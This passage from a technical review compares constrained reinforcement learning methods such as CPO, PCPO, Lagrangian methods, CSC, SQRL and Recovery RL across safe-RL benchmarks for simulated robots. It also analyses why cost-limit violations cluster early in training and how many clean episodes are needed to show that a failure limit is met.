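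The suite has three robots: a point robot, a two-wheeled car and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. Each robot has three types of task, which are to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a goal. Each type has two densities of obstacles, making 18 constrained tasks in total. The obstacles include hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins.

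Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, or a cost rate of 0.025. They used three random seeds per task and trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks as percentages of the values for unconstrained PPO.

| | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 109% | 113% | 100% |
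| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |

The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess cost, while CPO removed about 40% of it. CPO earned more than twice as much reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. CPO's cost rate was also about 2.4 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian, so it incurred extra cost earlier in training too.

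CPO did worst with Doggo, where its final excess was 107% of PPO's, compared with 35% for the point robot and 36% for the car. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to the limit, but it hardly did the tasks. Its reward was 5% of PPO's with TRPO-Lagrangian and zero with PPO-Lagrangian.

Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors for this reversal of the 2017 result. In his thesis, Achiam writes that finding CPO's limits in Safety Gym inspired a change of direction, which led to the PID Lagrangian methods.

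### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym relied on a software package that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite and added robots and tasks. It also introduced SafePO, a library of algorithms to run on the suite. The same research group built OmniSafe, a separate library, so agreement between the two libraries is weaker evidence than agreement between libraries from unrelated groups.

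The main comparison by Ji and colleagues covers 20 navigation tasks and six tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit is again 25. These averages for the navigation tasks are calculated from their scores at the end of training:

| | Reward as a share of PPO's | Average cost | Tasks above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 67% | 33 | 12 of 20 |
| PCPO | 40% | 29 | 11 of 20 |
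| TRPO-Lagrangian | 64% | 31 | 12 of 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 36% | 21 | 6 of 20 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 30% | 30 | 11 of 20 |

Here CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are almost equal on average, but the results differ between robots. CPO had the higher cost in seven of the eight tasks for the point robot and the car, as in Safety Gym. It had the lower cost in all four Doggo tasks, although Doggo had been its worst robot in the earlier study. The case for TRPO-Lagrangian over CPO is therefore much stronger for simple robots than for robots in general.

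CPO and PCPO stayed within the cost limit in all six speed tasks. Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm did so, but in their table TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.4 times the limit on the humanoid task, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 11% over the limit on the swimmer task.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives scores for the same six speed tasks and for eight navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the benchmark script uses five seeds. The table shows the navigation results at the end of training. Level 2 tasks have more obstacles than level 1 tasks.

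| Task (reward / cost) | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal, level 1 | 20.5 / 29 | 18.6 / 23 | 18.5 / 23 | 13.0 / 26 |
| Point goal, level 2 | 2.5 / 41 | 1.1 / 52 | 4.6 / 26 | 2.0 / 41 |
| Point button, level 1 | 4.0 / 40 | 2.7 / 49 | 6.9 / 31 | 4.6 / 21 |
| Point button, level 2 | 5.1 / 49 | 1.1 / 41 | 5.4 / 25 | 0.9 / 34 |
| Car goal, level 1 | 25.5 / 43 | 21.6 / 38 | 27.0 / 27 | 13.3 / 22 |
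| Car goal, level 2 | 3.6 / 33 | 1.6 / 48 | 3.7 / 40 | 1.6 / 14 |
| Car button, level 1 | 0.8 / 38 | 0.4 / 41 | −0.4 / 38 | 0.3 / 56 |
| Car button, level 2 | 0.2 / 49 | 0.7 / 50 | −1.7 / 20 | 0.8 / 48 |

CPO finished above the cost limit in all eight tasks and PCPO in seven. TRPO-Lagrangian finished above it in six, but by less than 2 in three of those. TRPO-Lagrangian had both a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO in four tasks.

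On the harder tasks, which were all but the two level 1 goal tasks, none of these methods earned much more than a quarter of unconstrained PPO's reward, and most still broke the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian's scores need particular caution. On the level 1 car goal task, its average cost was 22, with a standard deviation of 32. On the level 1 car button task, its average cost was 56 in OmniSafe but 12 in SafePO. CPO's average cost on the same task was 38 in OmniSafe and 44 in SafePO.

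### GUARD

A third group, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to isolate the effect of the safety mechanism. In *GUARD*, they built every algorithm on TRPO with the same network size, learning rate and target KL divergence, and tuned only the settings specific to each method. This comparison is cleaner than one between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which differ in their basic learning algorithm as well as in how they handle cost.

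GUARD has 72 predefined test settings, and its robots include a drone and two robot arms. Besides goal and push tasks, it has tasks in which the robot chases moving targets or defends an area from them. The cost limit is zero.

None of the constrained methods reliably reached zero cost. In Zhao and colleagues' summary of four representative settings, the Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs but lost a lot of reward with complex robots. CPO and PCPO earned rewards close to those of unconstrained TRPO but had higher costs, especially with complex robots. Zhao and colleagues note that this matches the Safety Gym results.

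Their conclusion that most algorithms learned safer behaviour when "ghosts", which move towards the robot, replaced stationary hazards is less secure. They measured cost as a fraction of TRPO's, which rose significantly when the hazards moved. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 100 and another method's rises from 20 to 30, the second method's score improves from 0.4 to 0.3 even though it has become less safe.

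### Is PCPO more cautious than CPO?

OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes CPO and PPO-Lagrangian as "radical" methods that pursue high reward while their violations fluctuate. It describes PCPO as more conservative, with lower reward and lower cost.

In the final scores, PCPO usually earned less reward than CPO, but its cost was not consistently lower. In OmniSafe's table, PCPO earned less reward in 13 of the 14 tasks but had a lower cost in only six. In the 20 navigation tasks of Ji and colleagues, PCPO earned less reward in 18, while its cost was lower in nine, higher in nine and the same in two. PCPO's average cost across these 20 tasks was lower than CPO's, but it would be higher without the ant's button task and the racecar's goal task.

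GUARD's results are similarly mixed. PCPO was much safer than CPO with the drone, but often slightly less safe in other cases. With the six-joint arm, it earned less reward than CPO and was no safer.

The case study's conclusion could still hold for training as a whole. It plots the costs of all training episodes in four tasks, whereas the tables cover only the end of training. PCPO's costs might fall to the limit sooner than CPO's but finish no lower. But the plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the average, which could include the worst violations. The case study also doesn't report how often each method exceeded the limit.

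Fluctuating cost seems to be a problem for PPO-Lagrangian rather than CPO. In all eight of OmniSafe's navigation tasks, the final cost had a larger standard deviation with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian's standard deviation was larger than CPO's in four tasks and smaller in the other four, so a learned multiplier does not always produce a wide spread. Adding PID control to PPO-Lagrangian reduced the standard deviation in all eight tasks.

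Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern during training. Costs oscillated around the limit under both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but they spent more time far above or below it under PPO-Lagrangian.

### Newer benchmarks

Recent benchmarks give less information about CPO and PCPO. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, but did not include CPO or PCPO. Its simulator runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to use ten seeds and 500 million steps per run, 50 times as many steps as OmniSafe used.

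With a cost limit of 25, the final PPO-Lagrangian policy was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and the version with a PID multiplier was safe in 19. But PPO-Lagrangian rarely earned high rewards, and it had the best reward among the safe policies in only two combinations. FOCOPS had the best safe reward in six and was safe in 83% of combinations.

PPO-Lagrangian did much better here than in OmniSafe's navigation tasks, where its final cost was above the limit in five of eight. Longer training may have given the multiplier time to settle, but the tasks and the code also differ.

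Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. The 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and about 22% with five. If OmniSafe's results vary as much, CPO's cost of 29 and PCPO's cost of 23 in the point goal task could differ by chance. Safety Gym's overall averages are more reliable than you would expect from three seeds, because they combine 54 runs of each method.

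*CRAX* also shows how much a ranking can depend on tuning. In the task where a point robot pushes a block, lowering PPO's clipping setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them ahead of FOCOPS. The final cost of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS stayed near the limit under most settings.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) does include OmniSafe's CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, on operations research problems instead of robots, but it leaves out PCPO.

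Other recent scores for CPO and PCPO come from papers that promote a competing method. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and PCPO's cost also rose noticeably above it. The Lagrangian methods also kept exceeding the limit. These comparisons are consistent with the benchmarks' finding that CPO and PCPO don't reliably keep to the limit in navigation, but they don't support the Safety Gym finding that Lagrangian methods do.

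### Why the results differ from the original papers

Achiam and colleagues found in 2017 that CPO approximately enforced the limit in every task, and the PCPO paper reported far fewer violations with PCPO than with CPO. Several differences between the studies could explain why the benchmarks disagree.

The type of task clearly affects whether CPO keeps costs within the limit. In both OmniSafe and SafePO, CPO met the limit in all six speed tasks. Under the same limit, its costs were too high in all eight of OmniSafe's navigation tasks and in 12 of SafePO's 20. A robot can sense and control its own speed at every step, but the cost of driving forward depends on where the obstacles are in that episode. Ji and colleagues likewise found more oscillation in tasks with more randomness.

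Random layouts can't be the whole explanation. Safety-Gymnasium has a Circle task like the one in the 2017 CPO paper, where the danger is crossing a boundary instead of hitting scattered obstacles. CPO exceeded the limit with four of the five robots. Its average cost with the point robot was 44, whereas the point mass in the 2017 paper had followed its limit almost exactly. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit with all five robots, so this version of the task is hard for both methods.

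Sparse costs don't explain the difference on their own either, because the costs in the 2017 tasks were sparse too.

Ray and colleagues left out CPO's cost shaping, which provides a safety margin, and this probably increased the violations. But in 2017, CPO had nearly met the limit without shaping. None of these benchmarks reports running Safety Gym with and without shaping, a test that would show how much it matters.

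CPO and a Lagrangian method respond differently to a cost estimate that is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each CPO update ends 10 units above its predicted cost. From a cost return of 35, CPO plans an update that reaches 25 but ends at 35 again. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising as long as the measured cost stayed above 25, so the same error could not keep the policy at 35 indefinitely.

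This fits Ray and colleagues' own explanation as well as the sustained excess in Safety Gym. It is still an inference, because they did not report how far CPO's predictions were from the measured costs. It also doesn't explain why CPO had lower costs than TRPO-Lagrangian with Doggo in the later study.

An infeasible starting policy can explain high costs early in training, but it doesn't explain the final scores well. In Safety Gym, CPO had about 330 updates to recover with the point robot and the car, and about 1,670 with Doggo. If it had still been recovering, it would also have been ignoring reward. Yet it earned 78% of PPO's reward, so some error must have kept pushing its cost back up.

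The experiments in the PCPO paper used a very small trust region, which slows CPO's recovery but not PCPO's correction. Zhao and colleagues used the same target KL divergence for both methods and found no consistent safety advantage for PCPO. That fits the idea that the small trust region favoured PCPO in the original experiments. Confirming it would require running both methods with several trust region sizes on the same tasks, which none of these benchmarks reports doing.

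Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with two older code bases, OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms, using more than three random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average final costs, converted from multiples of that limit.

| Task | CPO: SafePO | OpenAI | RL-Safety | TRPO-Lagrangian: SafePO | OpenAI | RL-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car button | 44 | 91 | 83 | 27 | 20 | 16 |
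| Car goal | 41 | 62 | 31 | 27 | 26 | 23 |
| Point button | 40 | 75 | 81 | 32 | 23 | 22 |
| Point goal | 28 | 50 | 51 | 23 | 24 | 18 |

CPO's cost was 1.5 to 2.1 times as high with OpenAI's code as with SafePO, so the implementation may partly explain its poor result in Safety Gym. But for these two robots, CPO exceeded the limit in all twelve cases, and its cost was always higher than that of TRPO-Lagrangian from the same code base, though the size of the gap depended on the code.

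Across the six speed tasks and three code bases, CPO exceeded the cost limit in four of 18 cases and TRPO-Lagrangian in six. The choice of code base does not determine how the two methods compare on these tasks.

Implementation differences may also explain why two studies disagree about how CPO behaves when the cost limit is zero. In GUARD, CPO's reward stayed close to TRPO's. In tests by Kanwar and colleagues, who used SafePO, CPO barely attempted the push, button and goal tasks, which is closer to what its recovery steps should produce. The two studies also used different tasks, so the code is only one possible cause.

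In the original paper, PCPO's largest advantage was the lower total cost it accumulated before reaching a given reward, whereas OmniSafe and SafePO report cost after a fixed amount of training. The results are compatible if PCPO reduces cost quickly at first and then levels off at about the same cost as CPO, but a table of final costs can't confirm or rule that out.

This does not explain the conflict over CPO, because the 2017 study and Safety Gym both published learning curves. Safety Gym also reported the cost rate over all of training, and CPO was worse than the Lagrangian methods on that measure too.

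### Missing tests of conservative safety critics

None of these suites tests CSC. Safety Gym came out a year before CSC, but GUARD, Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe's on-policy benchmark, *CRAX* and *SafeOR-Gym* came later and also leave it out. These benchmarks therefore don't support the claim that CSC has fewer failures than CPO, and they don't compare CSC with PCPO or a Lagrangian method.

The closest substitutes for CSC in GUARD are two methods that change an action before the robot takes it. Safety Layer uses a linear model to predict the cost of the next step and moves the action to the nearest one that should be safe. Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) learns a critic for long-term cost, as CSC does, and adjusts the action to lower the critic's estimate. Neither method uses CSC's conservative loss or rejects actions and samples again.

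These methods worked well with simple robots such as the drone and the three-joint arm, but they performed poorly with the ant. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function for a complex robot. CSC's filter also depends on a learned estimate, so it could have the same problem.

GUARD provides little evidence on whether action correction is safe from the beginning of training. For the first third of each run, Zhao and colleagues trained both methods with ordinary TRPO to collect data for the cost models, so any violations in that period came from an unconstrained policy.

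## Why violations cluster early in training, and what reduces them

In the CSC experiments, most violations came early in training, as we might expect when an agent learns from scratch and has the least information about danger at the start. The average failure rate fell below the limit only after about 500 episodes. In other experiments, violations came later or continued throughout training.

### The first policy

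An untrained policy chooses its actions almost at random. How much harm this does depends on whether staying safe takes skill. A legged robot has to learn to stay upright, and a robot hand has to learn not to drop what it holds, so both tend to fail often at first. But the ant in Ant-Circle couldn't leave the safe strip until it had learned to run, so its cost spiked later. A robot also can't break a speed limit until it has learned to move fast enough.

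Early violations also depend on how strict the limit is. In the VaR-CPO tests, an untrained ant met its limit with a battery of 500 units but not with one of 50.

If the initial policy exceeds the cost limit, violations continue until the method brings the cost down, which can take many updates with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier and fewer with PCPO.

### How many clean episodes show that a policy is safe

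Even if a policy has stopped failing, it takes many episodes to establish that it is safe. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is below 5%, a clean run shows at 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than $p$. The number of clean episodes required is

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

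The table also gives the standard error of a failure rate estimated from 100 episodes, as a percentage of the true rate.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 100 episodes | Relative standard error | Clean episodes needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 15% | 9 |
| 3% | 3 | 57% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 316% | 2,995 |

A limit of 3% therefore requires about 100 clean episodes, and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. At 500 steps per episode, the stricter test takes 1.5 million steps. A single failure during the test for the 3% limit raises the requirement from 99 episodes to 157. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 1%, well below the 3% limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 99 episodes without a failure.

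These figures apply to one fixed policy, but a learning agent changes its policy after every batch. If it updates every twenty episodes, there is never this much evidence that the current policy meets a 3% limit, so we have to assume that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in risk. The trust region is meant to justify this assumption, but the worst-case bounds are too loose to confirm it.

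Rare failures also make the cost gradient noisy. Tangri and Calliess describe a 0/1 violation signal as extremely sparse and inefficient to learn from, and find that estimates based on it become unstable as the permitted probability of violation shrinks. As the table shows, a policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes usually produces no failures in a batch of 100, while one that fails in 30% produces plenty to learn from.

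This noise is therefore worst late in training, when failures have become rare. It helps explain why violations recur near the limit, but not why they cluster at the start. A policy that fails in 6% of episodes, twice the limit of 3%, has a 14% chance of failing at most three times in 100 episodes. After such a batch, the agent would treat the policy as within the limit.

### A critic that has seen few failures

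A safety critic has to learn from failures before it can prevent them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute CSC's early failures to errors in the new critic, which they say also break CSC's guarantee during this period.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem with new critics. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), also filters actions with a critic, but without CSC's conservative loss. Early in training, the critic was too pessimistic. It predicted that most actions would lead to failure and rejected most of the safe ones.

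A critic can be too pessimistic and still fail to prevent accidents. Suppose an untrained critic estimates a risk of about 0.5 for every action, and the filter accepts only actions with an estimate of at most 0.1. The filter rejects everything, and the agent falls back on the action with the lowest estimate. But the small differences between the estimates are arbitrary, so this action is no safer than one chosen at random.

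Data from the first policies can also make the critic overestimate risk. Suppose a robot steps carefully onto a narrow bridge. From there, a clumsy policy would fall off 80% of the time and a skilled one 2%. A critic that learns from the clumsy policy will estimate the risk of that first step at about 80%, however careful the step was. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the filter was active, so that its estimates reflect more cautious behaviour.

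### Violations later in training

Violations can return when an agent tries something new. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. SAC's reward dropped sharply at several points in training, mainly because it explored new policies, some of which were unsafe and ended episodes early.

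Kanwar and colleagues argue that an agent that has become too cautious may have to accept more cost for a while to make progress. They add that Lagrangian methods have difficulty recovering from excessive caution once the penalty is high, particularly when costs are sparse or binary.

CSC's multiplier rule suggests why violations cluster early in training. With a learning rate of 0.04 and a failure limit of 3%, a batch in which 23% of episodes fail raises the multiplier by 0.008, while a batch without failures lowers it by only 0.0012. Undoing the effect of ten such failing batches would therefore take about 67 batches without failures. During that time the agent may look safe because it attempts very little, and failures can return once the penalty has fallen enough for it to try the task again.

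With some methods, violations continue through much of training instead of clustering early. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' tests of multiplier controllers, plain PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit for 81% of training on the RacecarGoal task. In OmniSafe's navigation tasks, CPO still exceeded the limit at the end of training in all eight cases. Starting with a safer policy would not by itself correct errors that last this long.

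The share of failures that come early also depends on the length of the run. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of its first 500 episodes and in 2% of all later ones. It fails 100 times in the first 500 episodes and another 100 times in the next 5,000. If the run continues past 5,500 episodes, most of the failures come after the first 500, even though the early failure rate was ten times as high.

### Giving the critic labelled examples

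One way to reduce early failures is to give the critic examples of dangerous states before training begins. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this in their car navigation task by adding 1,000 recorded steps, as much data as two full episodes, to the stored data. Each step was labeled safe or unsafe depending on whether the car was inside a trap.

The baselines failed less often with the extra data, but CSC improved the most. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to its conservative loss, which comes from a method designed for fixed data sets. The comparison with CPO is less informative, because CPO normally learns from a fresh batch at each update and so benefits little from stored data. The results come from one task, and the paper presents them only as graphs.

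The labels also contained information that the agent wouldn't normally receive. They marked every step inside a trap as unsafe, while the ordinary failure signal stays at 0 until the car's 25th step there. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more informative labels rather than from having data in advance. A test with the same 1,000 steps and the ordinary failure signal would separate the two effects.

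An advantage of this approach is that the data need not contain any catastrophic failures. A person could drive the car into a trap and out again before the 25th step. But someone has to know where the traps are and label the data, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that labelling by hand isn't cheap.

### Pretraining on an easier task

SQRL learns about danger in a setting where failures are tolerable, then applies what it learned to a new task. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the first stage could take place in simulation, on a slow-moving robot, or with a person nearby. They also mention existing records of accidents, such as car crashes.

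During pretraining, the agent learns a policy and a safety critic. It chooses actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. In the new task, the agent samples several actions, discards those above the threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all exceed the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy toward proposing safer actions.

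Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments:

- In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements can take a narrow bridge between two lava pits or a longer route around them. Pretraining lasted 50,000 steps, with 30 steps per episode.
- A four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to run at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 steps. It then had to run at 0.4 metres per second or, in another test, on a surface with 25% more friction.
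- A five-fingered hand practised turning a cube for a million steps, then had to turn it further without dropping it.

In the new task, the agent trained with SQRL fell into the lava 1% of the time. At the higher speed, the Minitaur robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. The robot hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it performed the task better with SAC.

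SAC had the same pretraining but no safety critic, so the comparison measures what the critic adds. Measuring how much pretraining reduces failures would require another comparison, with an agent that learned the new task without pretraining.

### Why SQRL's threshold is not a failure limit

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout training on the new task. They assume that the critic is exact and that pretraining covered every state and action the agent will meet. They also assume that from any safe state, at least one action can lead to another safe state, and that the chance of an action leading directly to an unsafe state is either zero or higher than the threshold. They say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments.

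The last assumption rules out many ordinary accidents. With the default threshold of 0.1, it excludes a robot that has a 4% chance of falling at each step. The critic's default discount factor is 0.7, so it would give such a robot a risk of

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.04}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.96} \approx 0.085.$$

The filter would accept every action, although the robot would fall in 98% of 100-step episodes. With the same discount factor, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps counts as only 0.08, which is also below the threshold. SQRL's filter therefore mainly prevents immediate dangers.

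A higher discount factor lets the critic look further ahead, but it can make the estimates less useful. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that raising the factor too far spread the estimated risk across so many states that safe ones were hard to tell from unsafe ones.

The threshold still affects behaviour. In the lava task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took the long way round, while one with a threshold of 0.2 went straight between the pits. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold and discount factor during pretraining, because trying different values in the new task would be unsafe.

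### Learning from deliberate violations

Recovery RL also trains its critic before the agent attempts the task, but it uses a fixed set of recorded examples. During the task, a task policy trained to maximize reward proposes each action, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for that action is too high. SQRL can choose only from the actions its task policy proposes, whereas the recovery policy learns to reduce the estimated risk.

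The recordings have to contain violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various locations and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In Object Extraction, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a red block without toppling the blocks around it. They guided the arm towards the red block and added random movements once it was close enough to knock something over.

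Pretraining for Object Extraction used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. With fewer, performance dropped significantly. Removing pretraining did far more damage than keeping it but not updating the critic and recovery policy during training. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from what the agent learned in pretraining. This supports the view that ignorance of danger is a major cause of early violations, though the evidence comes from only one task.

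Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its total successes by its total violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks. It scored three times as high on a real surgical research robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They ran each method ten times in simulation and three times on the robot.

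Recovery RL included SQRL as a baseline and gave it the same recorded data and the same kind of critic as its own method. Two of SQRL's developers also worked on Recovery RL, so they knew SQRL well. However, the risk threshold and discount factor were chosen to suit Recovery RL and reused for SQRL, which may have put SQRL at a disadvantage. The paper did not test CPO, PCPO or CSC.

Recovery RL did not prevent every violation. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in such cases. This would help only if the warning came early enough for the person to act.

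### Starting from a safe policy

Training can also begin with a policy that already meets the limit. The ant with the larger battery started this way, and under VaR-CPO it never ran out of battery during training. A feasible start also lets C-TRPO use its barrier from the first update, without taking recovery steps first.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, CSC will fail on difficult tasks, such as those where the robot is unstable. Their own walking robot started with a controller that could keep it standing. For future work, they suggest starting with simple tasks in which safety is easier and gradually moving to harder ones. In SQRL's Minitaur experiment, a small example of this approach, the robot learned to run slowly before it had to run faster.

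A safe starting policy protects the agent only while the agent still behaves much like that policy. For example, knowing that a controller keeps a robot standing doesn't tell us that the robot can walk without falling. The starting policy also needs testing, and it takes about 100 episodes without a failure to support a failure limit of 3%. A controller that has been in use for years may already have a long enough record, but a newly trained one does not.

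### Failures before training starts

A method can appear safer during training because the count leaves out earlier failures. Srinivasan and colleagues plot failure rates during SQRL's pretraining but give no total. For the Minitaur robot, pretraining and training on the new task each lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 episodes. If the reported rates are per episode, we estimate that the robot fell about 50 times in 1,000 episodes of the new task with SQRL and about 150 times with SAC.

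Suppose SQRL's robot also fell in 20% of 1,000 pretraining episodes. That would add 200 falls, for a total of 250. Pretraining would then reduce the total only if a robot that learned the faster run from scratch fell more than 250 times. If the critic could be reused for five new tasks, the 200 falls would come to 40 per task.

Recovery RL's scores have the same problem because they leave out violations in the recorded data. Suppose two methods each succeed 100 times, one with 4 violations during training and the other with 49. Their scores are 20.2 and 2.0, a tenfold difference. If both used recorded data that contained 50 violations, counting these would lower the scores to 1.8 and 1.0. If only the first method needed the recorded data, the second would score higher, at 2.0 compared with 1.8.

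Counting every failure equally makes sense only if they all do similar harm. Falls in a simulator do almost none, and a violation that a person stages at low speed may do little. If pretraining failures do a tenth as much harm as later ones, the 200 falls in the Minitaur example are equivalent to only 20 later falls. But less harmful practice failures may also be less like the failures that the agent has to avoid. A simulator may not match the real robot, and a critic trained only on slow collisions may misjudge fast ones.
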